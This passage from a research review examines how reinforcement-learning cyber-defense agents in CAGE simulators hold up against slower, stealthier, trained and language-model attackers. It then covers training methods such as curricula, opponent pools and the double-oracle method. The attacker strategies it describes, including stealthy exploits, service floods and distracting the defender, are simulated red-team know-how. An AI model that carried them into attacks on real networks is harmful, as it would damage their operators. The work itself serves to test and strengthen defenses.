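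The choice of graph-based defender in this test also weakens the case for the graph explanation. King and colleagues built three versions. Two of them ignore the order in which the simulator lists machines, which is why they can transfer to new networks. The team tested the slow attackers against the third, which depends on that order and lost nearly all its skill when the order changed. Its success against slower attackers therefore can't come from ignoring the order. It could still come from the way the network combines information from neighboring points, or from having one policy that trained on both scripts.

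King and colleagues do not report two tests that would help to separate these explanations. The first would force the winner to use its Meander specialist against Sleepy-Meander. If its score recovered, the choice of specialist would explain the drop. The second would run the slow attackers against a defender that uses neither graphs nor a rule for recognizing the attacker, such as Wolk and colleagues' Multi-Ensemble, which King and colleagues had already included in their standard test. If its score also held steady, the graph would not be necessary for coping with a slower pace.

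An unchanged score against a slower attacker can also hide a weakness. A half-speed attacker makes about 50 moves in 100 steps, as many as the original makes in 50. The graph-based defender scored an estimated −7 against Sleepy-B-Line, close to its −6.59 in ordinary 50-step games against B-line, so it seems to have gained almost the full benefit of the slower pace. Against Sleepy-Meander, its score stayed near the −16.94 it got in 100-step games against ordinary Meander, well below its 50-step score of −9.86. This suggests that the defender handled the slower Meander less well than the unchanged score implies, though the comparison is rough because the defender loses points for a compromised machine at every step, even when the attacker pauses.

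### Quieter and louder attackers

CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition in the same series, has a larger network and a team of five learned defenders. Its attackers can look for services on a machine in two ways. An aggressive scan takes one time step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert. A stealthy scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, compared four attackers that use these options differently:

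- Default Red uses both scans equally often. It divides its attacks equally between the critical operational service and other services.
- Aggressive Red uses only the aggressive scan.
- Stealthy Red uses only the stealthy scan.
- Impact Red concentrates on disrupting the critical service.

Default Red already uses every action that the other three attackers use, so they differ from it only in how often they use each one. A defender trained on Default Red would have seen stealthy scans, though fewer of them. An attacker with a new way to hide would be a harder test.

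Singh and colleagues' main defenders are hierarchical. A master policy decides whether to investigate or recover, and a sub-policy then picks the exact action. In the Expert version, the master follows a hand-written rule to recover if a machine shows signs of compromise and investigate otherwise. In the Meta version, the master learns when to use each sub-policy, while the sub-policies stay fixed. The Collective version learns both levels at once. For comparison, the team trained two defenders without a hierarchy. In one, each critic learned from only its own part of the network, and in the other, the critics learned from the state of the whole network.

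The table gives the average score and standard deviation over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

| Defender | Default Red | Stealthy Red | Aggressive Red | Impact Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −129.53 ± 44.60 | −99.54 ± 38.28 | −118.16 ± 37.74 | −173.17 ± 64.04 |
| Meta | −181.62 ± 65.85 | −184.76 ± 91.40 | −207.66 ± 86.48 | −278.78 ± 97.76 |
| Collective | −237.61 ± 102.60 | −204.18 ± 83.24 | −282.50 ± 120.50 | −350.21 ± 115.25 |
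| No hierarchy, local critics | −179.80 ± 92.98 | −165.80 ± 53.45 | −227.93 ± 87.98 | −247.15 ± 71.53 |
| No hierarchy, whole-network critics | −245.66 ± 132.98 | −217.52 ± 115.06 | −255.98 ± 138.70 | −332.96 ± 108.13 |

These attackers may not have been held out. Singh and colleagues introduce the comparison as a test of how well the defenders generalize, but later describe Meta's −184.76 against Stealthy Red as the result of training from scratch, which suggests that Meta trained on that attacker. The table is therefore better evidence of how difficult each attacker is than of zero-shot transfer.

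Four of the five defenders scored better against Stealthy Red than against Default Red. Singh and colleagues explain that Stealthy Red attacks less often because it spends so long scanning. A scan followed by a four-step exploit takes Stealthy Red seven steps and Aggressive Red five. Quiet scanning also hides only one stage of the attack. An intruder still leaves malicious files on a compromised machine, and the Expert defender's rule responds to those files.

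The evidence for this pattern is stronger for some defenders than for others. The Expert defender's 30-point advantage against Stealthy Red is about five times the standard error of the difference, but the 14-point advantage of the defender with local critics is only 1.3 times the standard error. All the scores include about 60 points lost in a subnet the defenders can't protect. Without those points, the Expert defender loses an average of about 70 points against Default Red and about 40 against Stealthy Red, a reduction of 43%, compared with 23% when they are included.

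Stealthy Red is both quieter and slower than Default Red, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stealth. A quiet scan that took only one step might be much more dangerous. Testing that scan and a loud one that took three steps would separate the effects of stealth and speed.

Singh and colleagues also examined which parts of a defender depend on the attacker. They trained the investigating sub-policy on Aggressive Red, then briefly fine-tuned it on each of the other attackers. It learned about as well as a sub-policy trained from scratch. The recovery sub-policy worked against the other attackers without changes. The researchers explain that each attacker produces a different pattern of suspicious events for the investigating sub-policy to interpret, whereas the recovery sub-policy responds to clear signs of compromise.

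A defender with a new master policy trained to use the fine-tuned sub-policies scored −162.51 against Stealthy Red, compared with −184.76 for Meta. Against Impact Red it scored −264.96, compared with −278.78 for Meta. The first difference is about two standard errors and the second is about one, so fine-tuning seems to match training from scratch but has not clearly beaten it.

### Attackers that behave like people

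Unlike these edited scripts, human intruders learn from experience. In *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023) built an attacker based on instance-based learning theory, a psychological theory that people make choices by recalling the outcomes of similar past situations. They compared it in simulation with an efficient deterministic attacker trying to reach the operational server, and concluded that the human-like attacker can be more challenging.

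This fits Wolk and colleagues' finding that trained defenders struggled more with less predictable attackers. But the human-like attacker differs from the deterministic one in at least two ways: its choices vary, and it learns during the experiment. Testing against an attacker that made equally varied choices without learning would show how much each difference matters. The simulation also used a model of human behavior, so it does not show how a defender would perform against real people.

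### Harder attackers and unfamiliar attackers

When a reference defender trained on the new attacker is available, simple arithmetic separates the attacker's difficulty from its unfamiliarity. With D trained on attacker T, and D_H trained on the new attacker H:

J(D, H) − J(D, T) = [J(D_H, H) − J(D, T)] − [J(D_H, H) − J(D, H)]

The left-hand side is the raw change in D's score. The first bracket compares two defenders that each face their own training attacker, so it measures the difference in difficulty between the attackers. The second bracket is the transfer gap, the part of the change due to unfamiliarity.

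In McFadden and colleagues' cross-evaluation, the Meander specialist scored 42.0 points lower against Meander than the B-line specialist scored against B-line. Meander's greater difficulty therefore accounts for about half of the 85.1 points that the B-line specialist lost when it faced Meander instead. When the Meander specialist faced B-line, the same 42.0-point difference worked in its favor and hid most of its transfer gap. If the Meander specialist trained badly, however, Meander is easier than this difference suggests.

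Wolk and colleagues didn't train a defender on RandomMeander, so there is no such split for it. Transfer Learning scored −24.68 against RandomMeander without training on it, so a defender that had trained on it should be able to do at least that well. Tuned PPO scored −37.54, which makes its transfer gap at least 12.9 points. The cause is less certain for the other entries, four of which scored within 2.3 points of one another. They may share a weakness, or about −25 may be close to the best score this kind of defender can achieve against an attacker that keeps coming back.

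Sleepy-Meander was unfamiliar to the competition winner but not especially hard to stop. The graph-based defender scored about −17 against it over 100 steps. If the winner's worst result came from 100-step episodes, the winner scored about −346, and at least 329 of the points it lost were avoidable. If that result came from 30-step episodes, the winner scored about −117, and at least 111 of the lost points were avoidable.

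Impact Red, by contrast, appears to be harder. All five of Singh and colleagues' defenders scored worst against it. If Meta trained separately on each attacker, its drop from −181.62 against Default Red to −278.78 against Impact Red reflects difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The scoring rules could explain why Impact Red is harder. Defenders lose 10 points when the critical service is disrupted in the later phases of an episode, and between 1 and 3 when a user fails to reach another service. Under different scoring rules, Impact Red might not be the hardest attacker.

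How hard an attacker is to stop can also depend on whether the defender has had a chance to learn its behavior. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) found that people had more difficulty stopping B-line than Meander. Untrained baselines also have more difficulty with B-line. Yet five of Wolk and colleagues' six entries, after training on both scripts, scored better over 100 steps against B-line than against Meander. B-line takes a direct route, which is easy to learn but dangerous to a defender that doesn't know it.

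## Attackers with new actions and attackers trained to win

The slower, quieter and less predictable attackers described so far all used actions the defender had seen in training, and most followed a script that did not account for how the defender tends to act. A real intruder may probe the defender until something works, or may use a new technique. Researchers imitate the probing by training an attacker against a defender that has finished training, and the new techniques by giving that attacker actions that were not in the defender's training.

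### Training an attacker against a frozen defender

Once the researcher freezes the defender's weights, the defender becomes part of the attacker's environment, and PPO can train the attacker. If φ stands for the weights of the attacker's policy and r_A(t) for the attacker's reward at step t, training looks for the φ that maximizes

J_A(φ) = E[Σ_t r_A(t)]

over games against the frozen defender. If r_A is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, a perfect solution is the best-response attacker. Training may stop far short of it. The large rewards come only at the end of a long chain of actions, and a competent defender breaks the chain before the attacker has learned where it leads.

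In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh, Meijer (2024) shows how much help an attacker can need in training. Meijer trained a PPO defender against the scripted attackers B-line and Meander in the CAGE 2 network, then trained an attacker limited to the scripts' actions. When trained from scratch against this defender, the attacker could not learn which actions were valid. Meijer therefore trained it first against a defender that only monitored, for 600,000 steps, until it could disrupt the operational server within 25 steps. Against the real defender, this attacker still could not leave the first subnet, and it needed another 2 million steps of training.

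The attacker also needed its own reward, because reversing the defender's was not effective. Under some alternatives, the attacker collected points repeatedly by taking a machine, losing it to a Restore and taking it again. Meijer settled on 25 points for disrupting the operational server and smaller amounts for progress toward it.

The defender averaged −119.3 against the trained attacker, compared with −23.4 against B-line and −27.5 against Meander. The attacker gained root on the operational server in 99.7% of episodes and disrupted it in 40.6%. One of its tactics was to escalate again on a user machine, which drew the defender away from the enterprise server that the attacker needed to keep. Meijer tested only this defender, which was not strong and scored close to the 12th-ranked competition entry.

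Meijer describes this as the first work to train an attacker that targets an autonomous network defender. When Molina-Markham and colleagues designed the FARLAND simulator in 2021, they described such an attacker but, according to Meijer, did not implement it.

A trained attacker may do badly only because its training failed to find an effective attack. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) trained a PPO attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 against the Expert defender of Singh and colleagues. The attacker repeated one discovery action at nearly every step and compromised nothing in 200 episodes. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) later trained other reinforcement-learning attackers against an Expert defender of the same design, and the best of them disrupted at least one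 machine in 78.5% of 200 episodes.

The failed attacker earned small bonuses for steps such as discovering machines, and it settled for those. The successful one was rewarded only for the defender's losses. Its design may also have contributed to its success, since it used one policy to set goals and another to act. The goals seem to have mattered little, because scrambling them left the attacker's action counts unchanged. Extra rewards made Meijer's attacker succeed but may have held this failed one back, so a researcher who tries only one reward function learns little if the attacker fails.

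Simulators can also make attackers harder to train. The designers of CAGE 2 expected people to train defenders, and Meijer found that the simulator did not update the attacker's observations after the defender removed it from a machine. A trained attacker would have kept acting as if it still held the machine. *HiComm* (2026) explains that the released CAGE 4 code gives the attacker no observations or rewards to learn from, so anyone who wants to train one has to build that interface first.

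### New actions in CAGE Challenge 2

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, combined a trained attacker with new actions. They added two to the CAGE 2 network:

- Denial of service floods a machine's network services. While the flood lasts, the attacker cannot advance its own attack on that machine, so the action serves mainly to disrupt services and distract the defender.
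- A stealthy exploit replaces the ordinary one. The defender's monitoring detects it 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

Nobody knew a good strategy for using these actions, so the team had to train attackers to find one. They expected the ordinary reward to give too little guidance and replaced it with one based on a behavior tree, a structure from robotics that breaks a task into smaller behaviors. Each behavior is marked as running, succeeded or failed. A "sequence" moves on to the next behavior when the current one succeeds, a "fallback" tries an alternative when one fails, and a "parallel" runs several at once.

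The attacker's tree pays for progress through four stages:

1. Flood at least three of the 13 machines. A parallel watches every machine and pays the attacker each time it starts a flood.
2. Discover a server in the enterprise subnet while holding root in the user subnet, then exploit an enterprise server.
3. Make the same kind of move from the enterprise subnet to the operational server.
4. Disrupt the operational server, and keep doing so.

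When denial of service is unavailable, the tree requires no floods. The team trained one version of the attacker with only the tree's reward and another that also received the current stage as an input. They trained a comparison attacker on the plain CAGE reward, under which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, except the penalty for Restore. The team trained each kind of attacker four times, for 1.25 million steps per run, and kept the most successful.

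The defenders were the CAGE 2 competition winner and KEEP, King and colleagues' graph-based defender. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server, over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. B-line and Meander scored 0 against both defenders.

| Defender | New actions | Plain reward | Tree reward | Tree reward, stage known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | None | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
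| Competition winner | Denial of service | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Competition winner | Stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Competition winner | Both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Denial of service | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| KEEP | Stealthy exploit | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | Both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

B-line needs about 15 steps even when unopposed, so an attacker that disrupts the operational server in 73 of 100 steps faces little effective resistance.

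The competition winner lost to an attacker that reached 0.66 with the same actions as B-line and Meander, on the same network. The weakness must therefore lie in how the winner responds to an unfamiliar strategy. Its rule for choosing a specialist is a likely cause, because King and colleagues had already seen it pick the wrong one against a slower Meander. The specialists might also fail on their own, and Potteiger and colleagues do not separate the two possibilities.

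KEEP protected the operational server until its attacker gained new actions. With the original actions, none of the three kinds of trained attacker disrupted the server, but one reduced the defender's score to −42.1, compared with −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. The lack of disruption is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one training method and a modest number of runs.

The plain-reward attackers' results show that such a zero can be misleading. If the team had trained only those attackers, the winner would have appeared to concede the operational server in 3% of steps instead of 66%, and KEEP would have appeared immune to denial of service. Telling the attacker which stage it had reached had much less effect than changing the reward. It sped up learning against KEEP on average, but the two tree-reward attackers ended with similar results.

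Even the stronger attackers were probably not best responses. An attacker that has denial of service does not have to use it, so adding the action cannot make the best possible attacker worse. But the attackers' measured success against the winner fell from 0.66 to 0.61 when the team added denial of service to the original actions, and their success against KEEP fell from 0.71 to 0.63 when the team added it to the stealthy exploit. The tree may be the cause, since it requires three floods before it rewards an advance on the operational server, and those floods take time. Both defenders are therefore probably somewhat more vulnerable than the table indicates.

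### Retraining the defender

Potteiger and colleagues then froze the stage-aware attacker and continued training KEEP against a mixture of that attacker, B-line and Meander. They left out the competition winner because its switching rule did not fit their training method. The table gives KEEP's average scores, with the attacker's success in brackets.

| New actions | Trained attacker, before | Trained attacker, after | B-line, after (before: −14.9) | Meander, after (before: −16.8) |
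|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0) | −35.9 (0) | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Denial of service | −392.4 (0.43) | −21.3 (0) | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 (0.71) | −55.2 (0.08) | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 (0.63) | −39.7 (0) | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both new actions available, KEEP scored 879.2 points lower against the trained attacker than against B-line. After retraining, it scored only 24.8 points below its old B-line score, so the transfer gap accounts for the other 854.4 points, or 97% of the drop. KEEP already had the actions it needed to stop an attacker whose exploits are nearly invisible, but it had not learned when to use them. Without the new actions, retraining gained only 6.2 points, which suggests that most of the damage in that case was hard to avoid.

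Potteiger and colleagues call the loss against the old scripts marginal. With both new actions, it was 6.3 points against B-line and 2.0 against Meander. With the stealthy exploit alone, however, KEEP lost 10.0 points against B-line, making that score about two-thirds worse. That loss is small compared with the gain of 702.3 points against the trained attacker, but noticeable for a defender that will mostly face familiar attacks.

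A more serious limit is that the team scored the retrained defender against the same attacker it had just trained on, so the attacker was not held out. The attacker's near-zero success rate shows that KEEP learned to stop this attacker, but not whether it could stop another one with the same new actions. The team had trained four attackers for each setting and selected only one, so it could have run a mild held-out test with the other three. A harsher test would be to train a new attacker against the retrained defender. Meijer points out that *Adversarial Policies* reported this problem in simulated robot games, where retraining protected the victim against one learned opponent but repeating the attack found another that could beat it. Repeated rounds of attacker and defender training are meant to address this.

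### Language-model attackers

An attacker built on a large language model starts with some knowledge of how intrusions work, so it does not have to learn everything by trial and error. At least three papers from 2026 test learned defenders against such attackers, all in simulators.

In their first experiment, Shaikh and colleagues let 14 openly available language models choose every action against the Expert defender in CAGE 4. Eight never compromised a machine beyond their starting foothold. The best, QwQ-32B, did so in 30% of 200 episodes. The team also tested a hybrid, in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, set a goal every 20 steps or after a failed action, and a PPO policy chose the actions. The hybrid compromised at least one machine in every episode, but that is a weak test of an attacker, and the paper does not report the defender's score. The reward was also designed for the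 hybrid, which the team acknowledges put its attacker without a language model at a disadvantage.

The later experiment in *No One Architecture Fits All* used a stricter measure, the share of episodes in which the attacker disrupted at least one machine. The team added Cyberwheel, a simulator that can model much larger networks, and trained reinforcement-learning attackers separately in each setting. The language models received no extra training.

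| Network and frozen defender | Best reinforcement-learning attacker | Best language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, Expert defender | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines, hierarchical defender | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines, hierarchical defender | 0.0% | 55.0% |

The bottom row is another case in which the search for a strong attack failed. The reinforcement-learning attackers always compromised a machine on the largest network but gained root in at most 3.5% of episodes. Foundation-Sec, a language model trained on security texts, gained root in 91.0% of episodes against the same defender, so root was reachable despite the defender. In CAGE 4 the same model gained root in 96.0% of episodes but rarely disrupted anything afterwards. Shaikh and colleagues did not run the simulators' own scripts through this test, so their figures do not show how much more often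 the new attackers succeed than those scripts.

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the attacker rather than to choose its every move. A 7-billion-parameter planning model reads summaries of past games and proposes a strategy, and a second model turns the strategy into code that modifies the simulator's standard script. The attacker keeps its usual actions, but the code can change how often it uses them and which machines it favors. The simulator then plays the new attacker against a frozen defender, and the team uses the outcome to train the planner.

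The table gives average defender scores in CAGE 4. The PPO attacker learned to choose actions directly, without a language model. The H-MARL defenders are hierarchical and come from Singh and colleagues. MARL is a simpler team of PPO defenders.

| Defender | Standard script | PPO attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −498.74 | −2083.68 |
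| H-MARL, version 3 | −132.63 | −271.88 | −598.09 | −849.85 |
| H-MARL, version 4 | −940.87 | −314.52 | −1701.01 | −2241.72 |
| MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −435.84 | −1716.73 |

The trained planner produced the most damaging attacker against all four defenders. The untrained planner also did well, although its scores leave out programs that failed to run. The PPO attacker trained for 4 million steps, over three times as many as the planner, yet version 4 of H-MARL scored 626 points better against it than against the standard script. This PPO attacker therefore cannot have been a best response, which must do at least as much damage as every available script. PPO did better in Cyberwheel, where, on a network of 15 machines, it cut the defender's reward from 4,574.59 to −66.35, slightly lower than the defender's 35.70 against the trained planner.

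The language model may not be necessary for these results, because a much simpler attacker lowered one defender's score by about as much. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote this attacker by hand, without a language model or automated search, as a second opponent for their audit of the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They adjusted the kinds of settings that Trident's planner controls, so that the standard script exploited machines and gained root sooner, returned to machines it already held, and spent more of its time there causing damage. The score of H-MARL's Expert version fell from −136.43 to −842.76, almost the same as its score against Trident, and KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65.

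A few sensible edits harmed H-MARL about as much as a trained language model did. Trident did nearly 1,000 points more damage to KEEP than the hand-written attacker did, but Masukawa and colleagues had retrained KEEP themselves, and Rice and colleagues found that retrained copies can differ widely. Three copies they trained with a repaired version of the published method scored between −189.97 and −316.72 against the standard script. That variation is much smaller than the difference between the two attacks, though copies might vary more against a stronger attacker.

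Neither team trained a defender on the new attackers, so it is unknown how much of this damage a defender could learn to prevent. An attacker that spends most of its time on disruption may be harder for any defender, even one trained against it. The results also do not establish an upper limit on what language-model attackers can do. The experiments used models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters and OpenAI's older GPT-4o, none of which was among the strongest available by late 2026.

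## Training against a range of attackers

Retraining KEEP against one learned attacker taught it to stop that attacker, but gave no assurance about the next one. A defender that trains on many attackers has more reason to learn what works against all of them. The researcher then has to decide what counts as doing well against a group. Most use the average. If the attacker in an episode is A with probability p(A), training looks for the policy π that maximizes

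J_avg(π) = Σ_A p(A) J(π, A)

The main alternative is to maximize the score against whichever attacker does the most damage:

J_worst(π) = min_A J(π, A)

The two objectives can favor different defenders, as these invented scores show.

| Defender (invented scores) | Fast attacker | Stealthy attacker | Average if 80% of attackers are fast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −10 | −60 | −20 | −60 |
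| Q | −30 | −35 | −31 | −35 |

P has the better average, but only when fast attackers make up more than about 56% of episodes. Q has the better worst case. The average is a reasonable measure for attacks that arrive regardless of the defense, such as automated scans of the whole internet. But an intruder who can find out that P is running would choose the stealthy attack every time, and P would score −60.

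Neither formula accounts for attackers outside the training set, so a defender can do well on either measure and still fail against a held-out attacker. Testing against held-out attackers is therefore necessary whichever objective is used.

### Sampling, sequences and curricula

The simplest way to maximize the average is to draw an attacker at random at the start of each episode, as Wolk and colleagues did with B-line and Meander. The expected update is then a weighted sum of the changes that would help against each attacker:

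∇J_avg(π) = Σ_A p(A) ∇J(π, A)

An attacker that lowers the defender's score by hundreds of points can dominate this sum even if it appears rarely. If two attackers require opposite changes to the policy, the updates partly cancel and the result may be a compromise. Training against one attacker can also help against another, which may be why King and colleagues' generalist did better against Meander than their Meander specialist did.

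Sequential training pits the defender against one attacker for many episodes before moving to the next. Each stage is easier to learn, but updates for the current attacker can overwrite what the policy learned about earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Returning to earlier attackers reduces the problem but requires more training.

A curriculum orders the training by difficulty. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) presented the FARLAND simulator as a way to gradually make training more complex. Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues later tested such a curriculum in simulation in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025). Each task combines a network with a goal for the defender. The attacker may try to steal data, hold machines to ransom or flood a service with traffic. It can also depart from its usual behavior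 by changing the time between its actions or imitating ordinary users. When the defender's average score reaches a set level, the program widens the range of tasks to include larger networks, more compromised machines and greater departures from the attacker's usual behavior. When the score falls too low, the program narrows the range again.

Training against a range of attackers works only if what the defender learns in one task carries over to the next. A network of 200 machines would give the defender about 3,000 possible actions, and the list would change whenever the network did. Molina-Markham and colleagues instead used a fixed list of general actions, such as isolating whichever machine the intrusion detector has flagged. They also kept rewards between 0 and 1 in every task, which should stop one attacker from dominating the training updates just because its damage is on a larger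 scale.

The team compared this curriculum with two other ways of choosing tasks. Random selection mostly produced tasks of medium difficulty. Making one small change at a time, without regard to difficulty, rarely produced the hardest tasks. The defender trained this way earned higher average rewards, but on easier tasks, so the rewards don't show that it was better. With the same amount of computation, defenders trained with the curriculum mastered harder tasks and larger networks than those trained with either alternative.

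The final test used an attack withheld from the curriculum defender's training, denial of service by a single flooding machine. The team compared this defender with one trained only on that attack. Both trained for 5 million steps and defended a network of 200 machines for 100 episodes. The curriculum defender did better. In a separate comparison with no active attack, however, a defender trained on a fixed task kept the network's services running more smoothly.

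The reference defender probably learned its task poorly, because a defender that has never seen an attack should not beat one that has mastered it. It trained at full difficulty from the start, whereas the curriculum began with easier tasks, so the advantage may come from the gradual start rather than the variety of attackers. Training a defender only on flooding, but on networks that grew in the same way, would help separate the two explanations. The held-out attack may also have been less new than it seems, because the team's list of attacker goals includes floods from many machines at once. If the curriculum included those, the defender had already trained against a similar attack.

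Molina-Markham and colleagues also trained a defender against attackers that increasingly disguised themselves as ordinary users. During training, it performed about as well as a defender that faced undisguised attackers. This shows that a defender can learn to handle disguise, but it doesn't test the defender against attackers it did not train on.

### Attackers with different goals

Galinkin and colleagues gave their ransomware and espionage attackers the same actions but different goals. The espionage attacker's goal is to steal data from one valuable machine. Both attackers can use an ordinary attack, which is more likely to succeed on a more vulnerable machine, or a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw the defender does not know about. They can also move between machines, wait, or end the game and collect their reward. The defender can scan, patch, restore, isolate and reconnect machines.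 Its sensors detect 60% of hostile activity and raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless activity.

Each attacker is a PPO policy that learns alongside the defender. The team trained defenders in four ways:

- The ransomware specialist faced only the ransomware attacker.
- The espionage specialist faced only the espionage attacker.
- The alternating defender, a single policy, faced one of the two attackers at random in each round.
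- The hierarchical defender also faced a random attacker in each round, but had two lower-level policies and a manager that chose between them at fixed intervals.

Training lasted 3,500 rounds. The alternating defender trained against the espionage attacker in 1,701 rounds and the ransomware attacker in 1,799, so it had about half as many rounds against each as a specialist had against its single attacker.

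The hierarchical defender had the highest mean score and the alternating defender had the highest interquartile mean, but their win rates suggest that these two generalists were almost equally good. The alternating defender won 31% of its games against ransomware, the best result in the experiment. Its average of 17.25% over the two attackers implies that it won only about 3.5% of its games against espionage. The hierarchical defender averaged 17.6%. Since no defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the espionage attacker, it must also have won about 31% against ransomware. Training on both attackers helped on average, but all four methods failed in the worst case, because every defender won fewer than one in 20 games against the espionage attacker. Galinkin and colleagues attribute the low win rates partly to the sensors, and expect better detection to improve them.

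The two generalists had trained on both types of attacker, so only the specialists were tested against an unseen type, when each faced the other's attacker. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that the specialists' skills transfer, though imperfectly, and cite the espionage specialist's performance against ransomware. Yet that specialist did very badly against ransomware by the interquartile mean. It may have won some games while losing many points in the others, which would be weak evidence of transfer.

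The unseen attacker in this test had a new goal but no new actions. The attackers also learned, so their strength depended partly on the defender they trained with. Galinkin and colleagues do not say which trained copies they used in the evaluation, so a low score might reflect an unfamiliar goal or a stronger attacker.

### Self-play and opponent pools

Training the attacker and defender together is called self-play, although in network defense they are different policies with different actions. The attacker improves along with the defender, so nobody has to design a sequence of harder opponents. In Galinkin and colleagues' experiment, the defenders scored well at first, but their scores fell toward zero as the attackers learned.

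Training is harder when the attacker also learns, because the defender's environment is no longer fixed. The same action in the same state can lead to different results from one update to the next. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) point out in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* that the usual guarantees of convergence no longer apply, and that each policy tends to overfit to its current opponent.

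Learning can then go in circles. Suppose the attacker favors the route through Enterprise0 and the defender learns to guard it. The attacker switches to Enterprise1, the defender follows, and the attacker returns to Enterprise0, which the defender no longer guards. The defender keeps adapting but gets no better at guarding the two routes.

An opponent pool stops this cycling by saving earlier attackers and continuing to use them in training. Its value depends on how varied those attackers are. In the example above, 50 saved attackers would use only two strategies. One way to add variety is to train attackers with different rewards. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster on British work in autonomous defense, describes attackers designed with the offensive security team of the telecoms company BT. One sought the fastest route to its target, and others sought the stealthiest route or the widest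 spread.

Another approach is to train both sides toward a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) does this with attackers and defenders in a version of CybORG. It estimates the value of each combination of their actions in each state, then looks for an equilibrium. In theory such strategies are stable against any opponent, but a neural network only approximates them, so the learned defender still needs testing against a newly trained attacker.

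### The double-oracle method

A pool also needs weights, because training equally against every saved attacker wastes effort on those that no longer pose a threat. The double-oracle method calculates the weights by treating the saved policies as the possible moves in a game. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play every saved defender against every saved attacker and record the average scores in a table.
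2. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each side a probability for each of its policies.
3. Train a new defender against the attackers' equilibrium mixture, and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture.
4. Add any new policy that beats the equilibrium score to the pool, and return to the first step. Stop when neither side can improve.

The result is a mixture of defenders. At the start of each episode, the system picks one at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

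McFadden and colleagues' cross-evaluation provides real data for part of one round. Suppose the pool starts with their two specialist defenders and the scripted attackers B-line and Meander. At equilibrium, the defending side uses the B-line specialist 17% of the time and the Meander specialist 83%. The attacking side plays B-line 42% of the time and Meander 58%. The defenders' expected score is −68.5.

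The next step calls for a defender that does better against this mixture of attackers. McFadden and colleagues' generalist scores −62.9 against it, so it joins the pool. In the new equilibrium, the defending side uses the generalist 32% of the time and the Meander specialist 68% of the time, and drops the B-line specialist. The expected score rises to −66.7. The best single defender in the worst case is the Meander specialist, at −79.0, so choosing at random gains about 12 points against an attacker that knows the probabilities but not which defender is running. (The original scores have wide confidence intervals, and a full round would also train a new attacker, so these figures illustrate the method and are not a result.)

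### What the guarantee needs

Eghtesad and colleagues state two conditions under which the double-oracle method is certain to reach an equilibrium of the full game. Each side must have a finite number of possible policies, and the best responses must be exact. Each round then either adds a new policy or ends the search, so the search must eventually end because the number of policies is finite. When it ends, neither side can do better by switching to another policy, whether or not that policy is in the pool.

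If the game is also zero-sum, so that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the defenders' mixture guarantees a minimum average score against every attacker the game allows, including those absent from training. Sampling from a fixed set of attackers does not provide this guarantee.

Reinforcement learning does not find exact best responses, so the method can stop too early. If the newly trained attacker fails to beat the current defenders, training may have missed a better attacker. This happened when Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers on the plain CAGE reward.

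An approximate guarantee is possible if the error is known. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, note that if each response is within ε of the best one, the method gives an equilibrium that is also accurate to within ε. They derive a bound for one source of error, which arises when a policy considers only some of its possible actions. If leaving out the other actions costs at most Δ at any single decision, then

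total loss ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. With their value of γ = 0.99, a loss of up to 1 point per decision could add up to 100 points. The bound assumes that the policy chooses perfectly among the actions it does consider, so it leaves out the errors of training itself. Nobody can read those off a finished policy.

The guarantee weakens further when the game is not zero-sum. An attacker may then have a more harmful strategy that it doesn't use because another serves its goals better. If the real attacker has different preferences from the simulated one, the defender can lose more than it would at the equilibrium. A game can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the method finds only one. Even a perfect solution covers only the actions in the game, so the guarantee does not apply to an attacker with a new exploit.

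### Results from double-oracle training

Eghtesad and colleagues tested the method on a game played over ten servers. Each probe of a server increases the attacker's chance of taking control of it. The defender can reset a server, which erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven time steps. The researchers computed the best responses with deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action.

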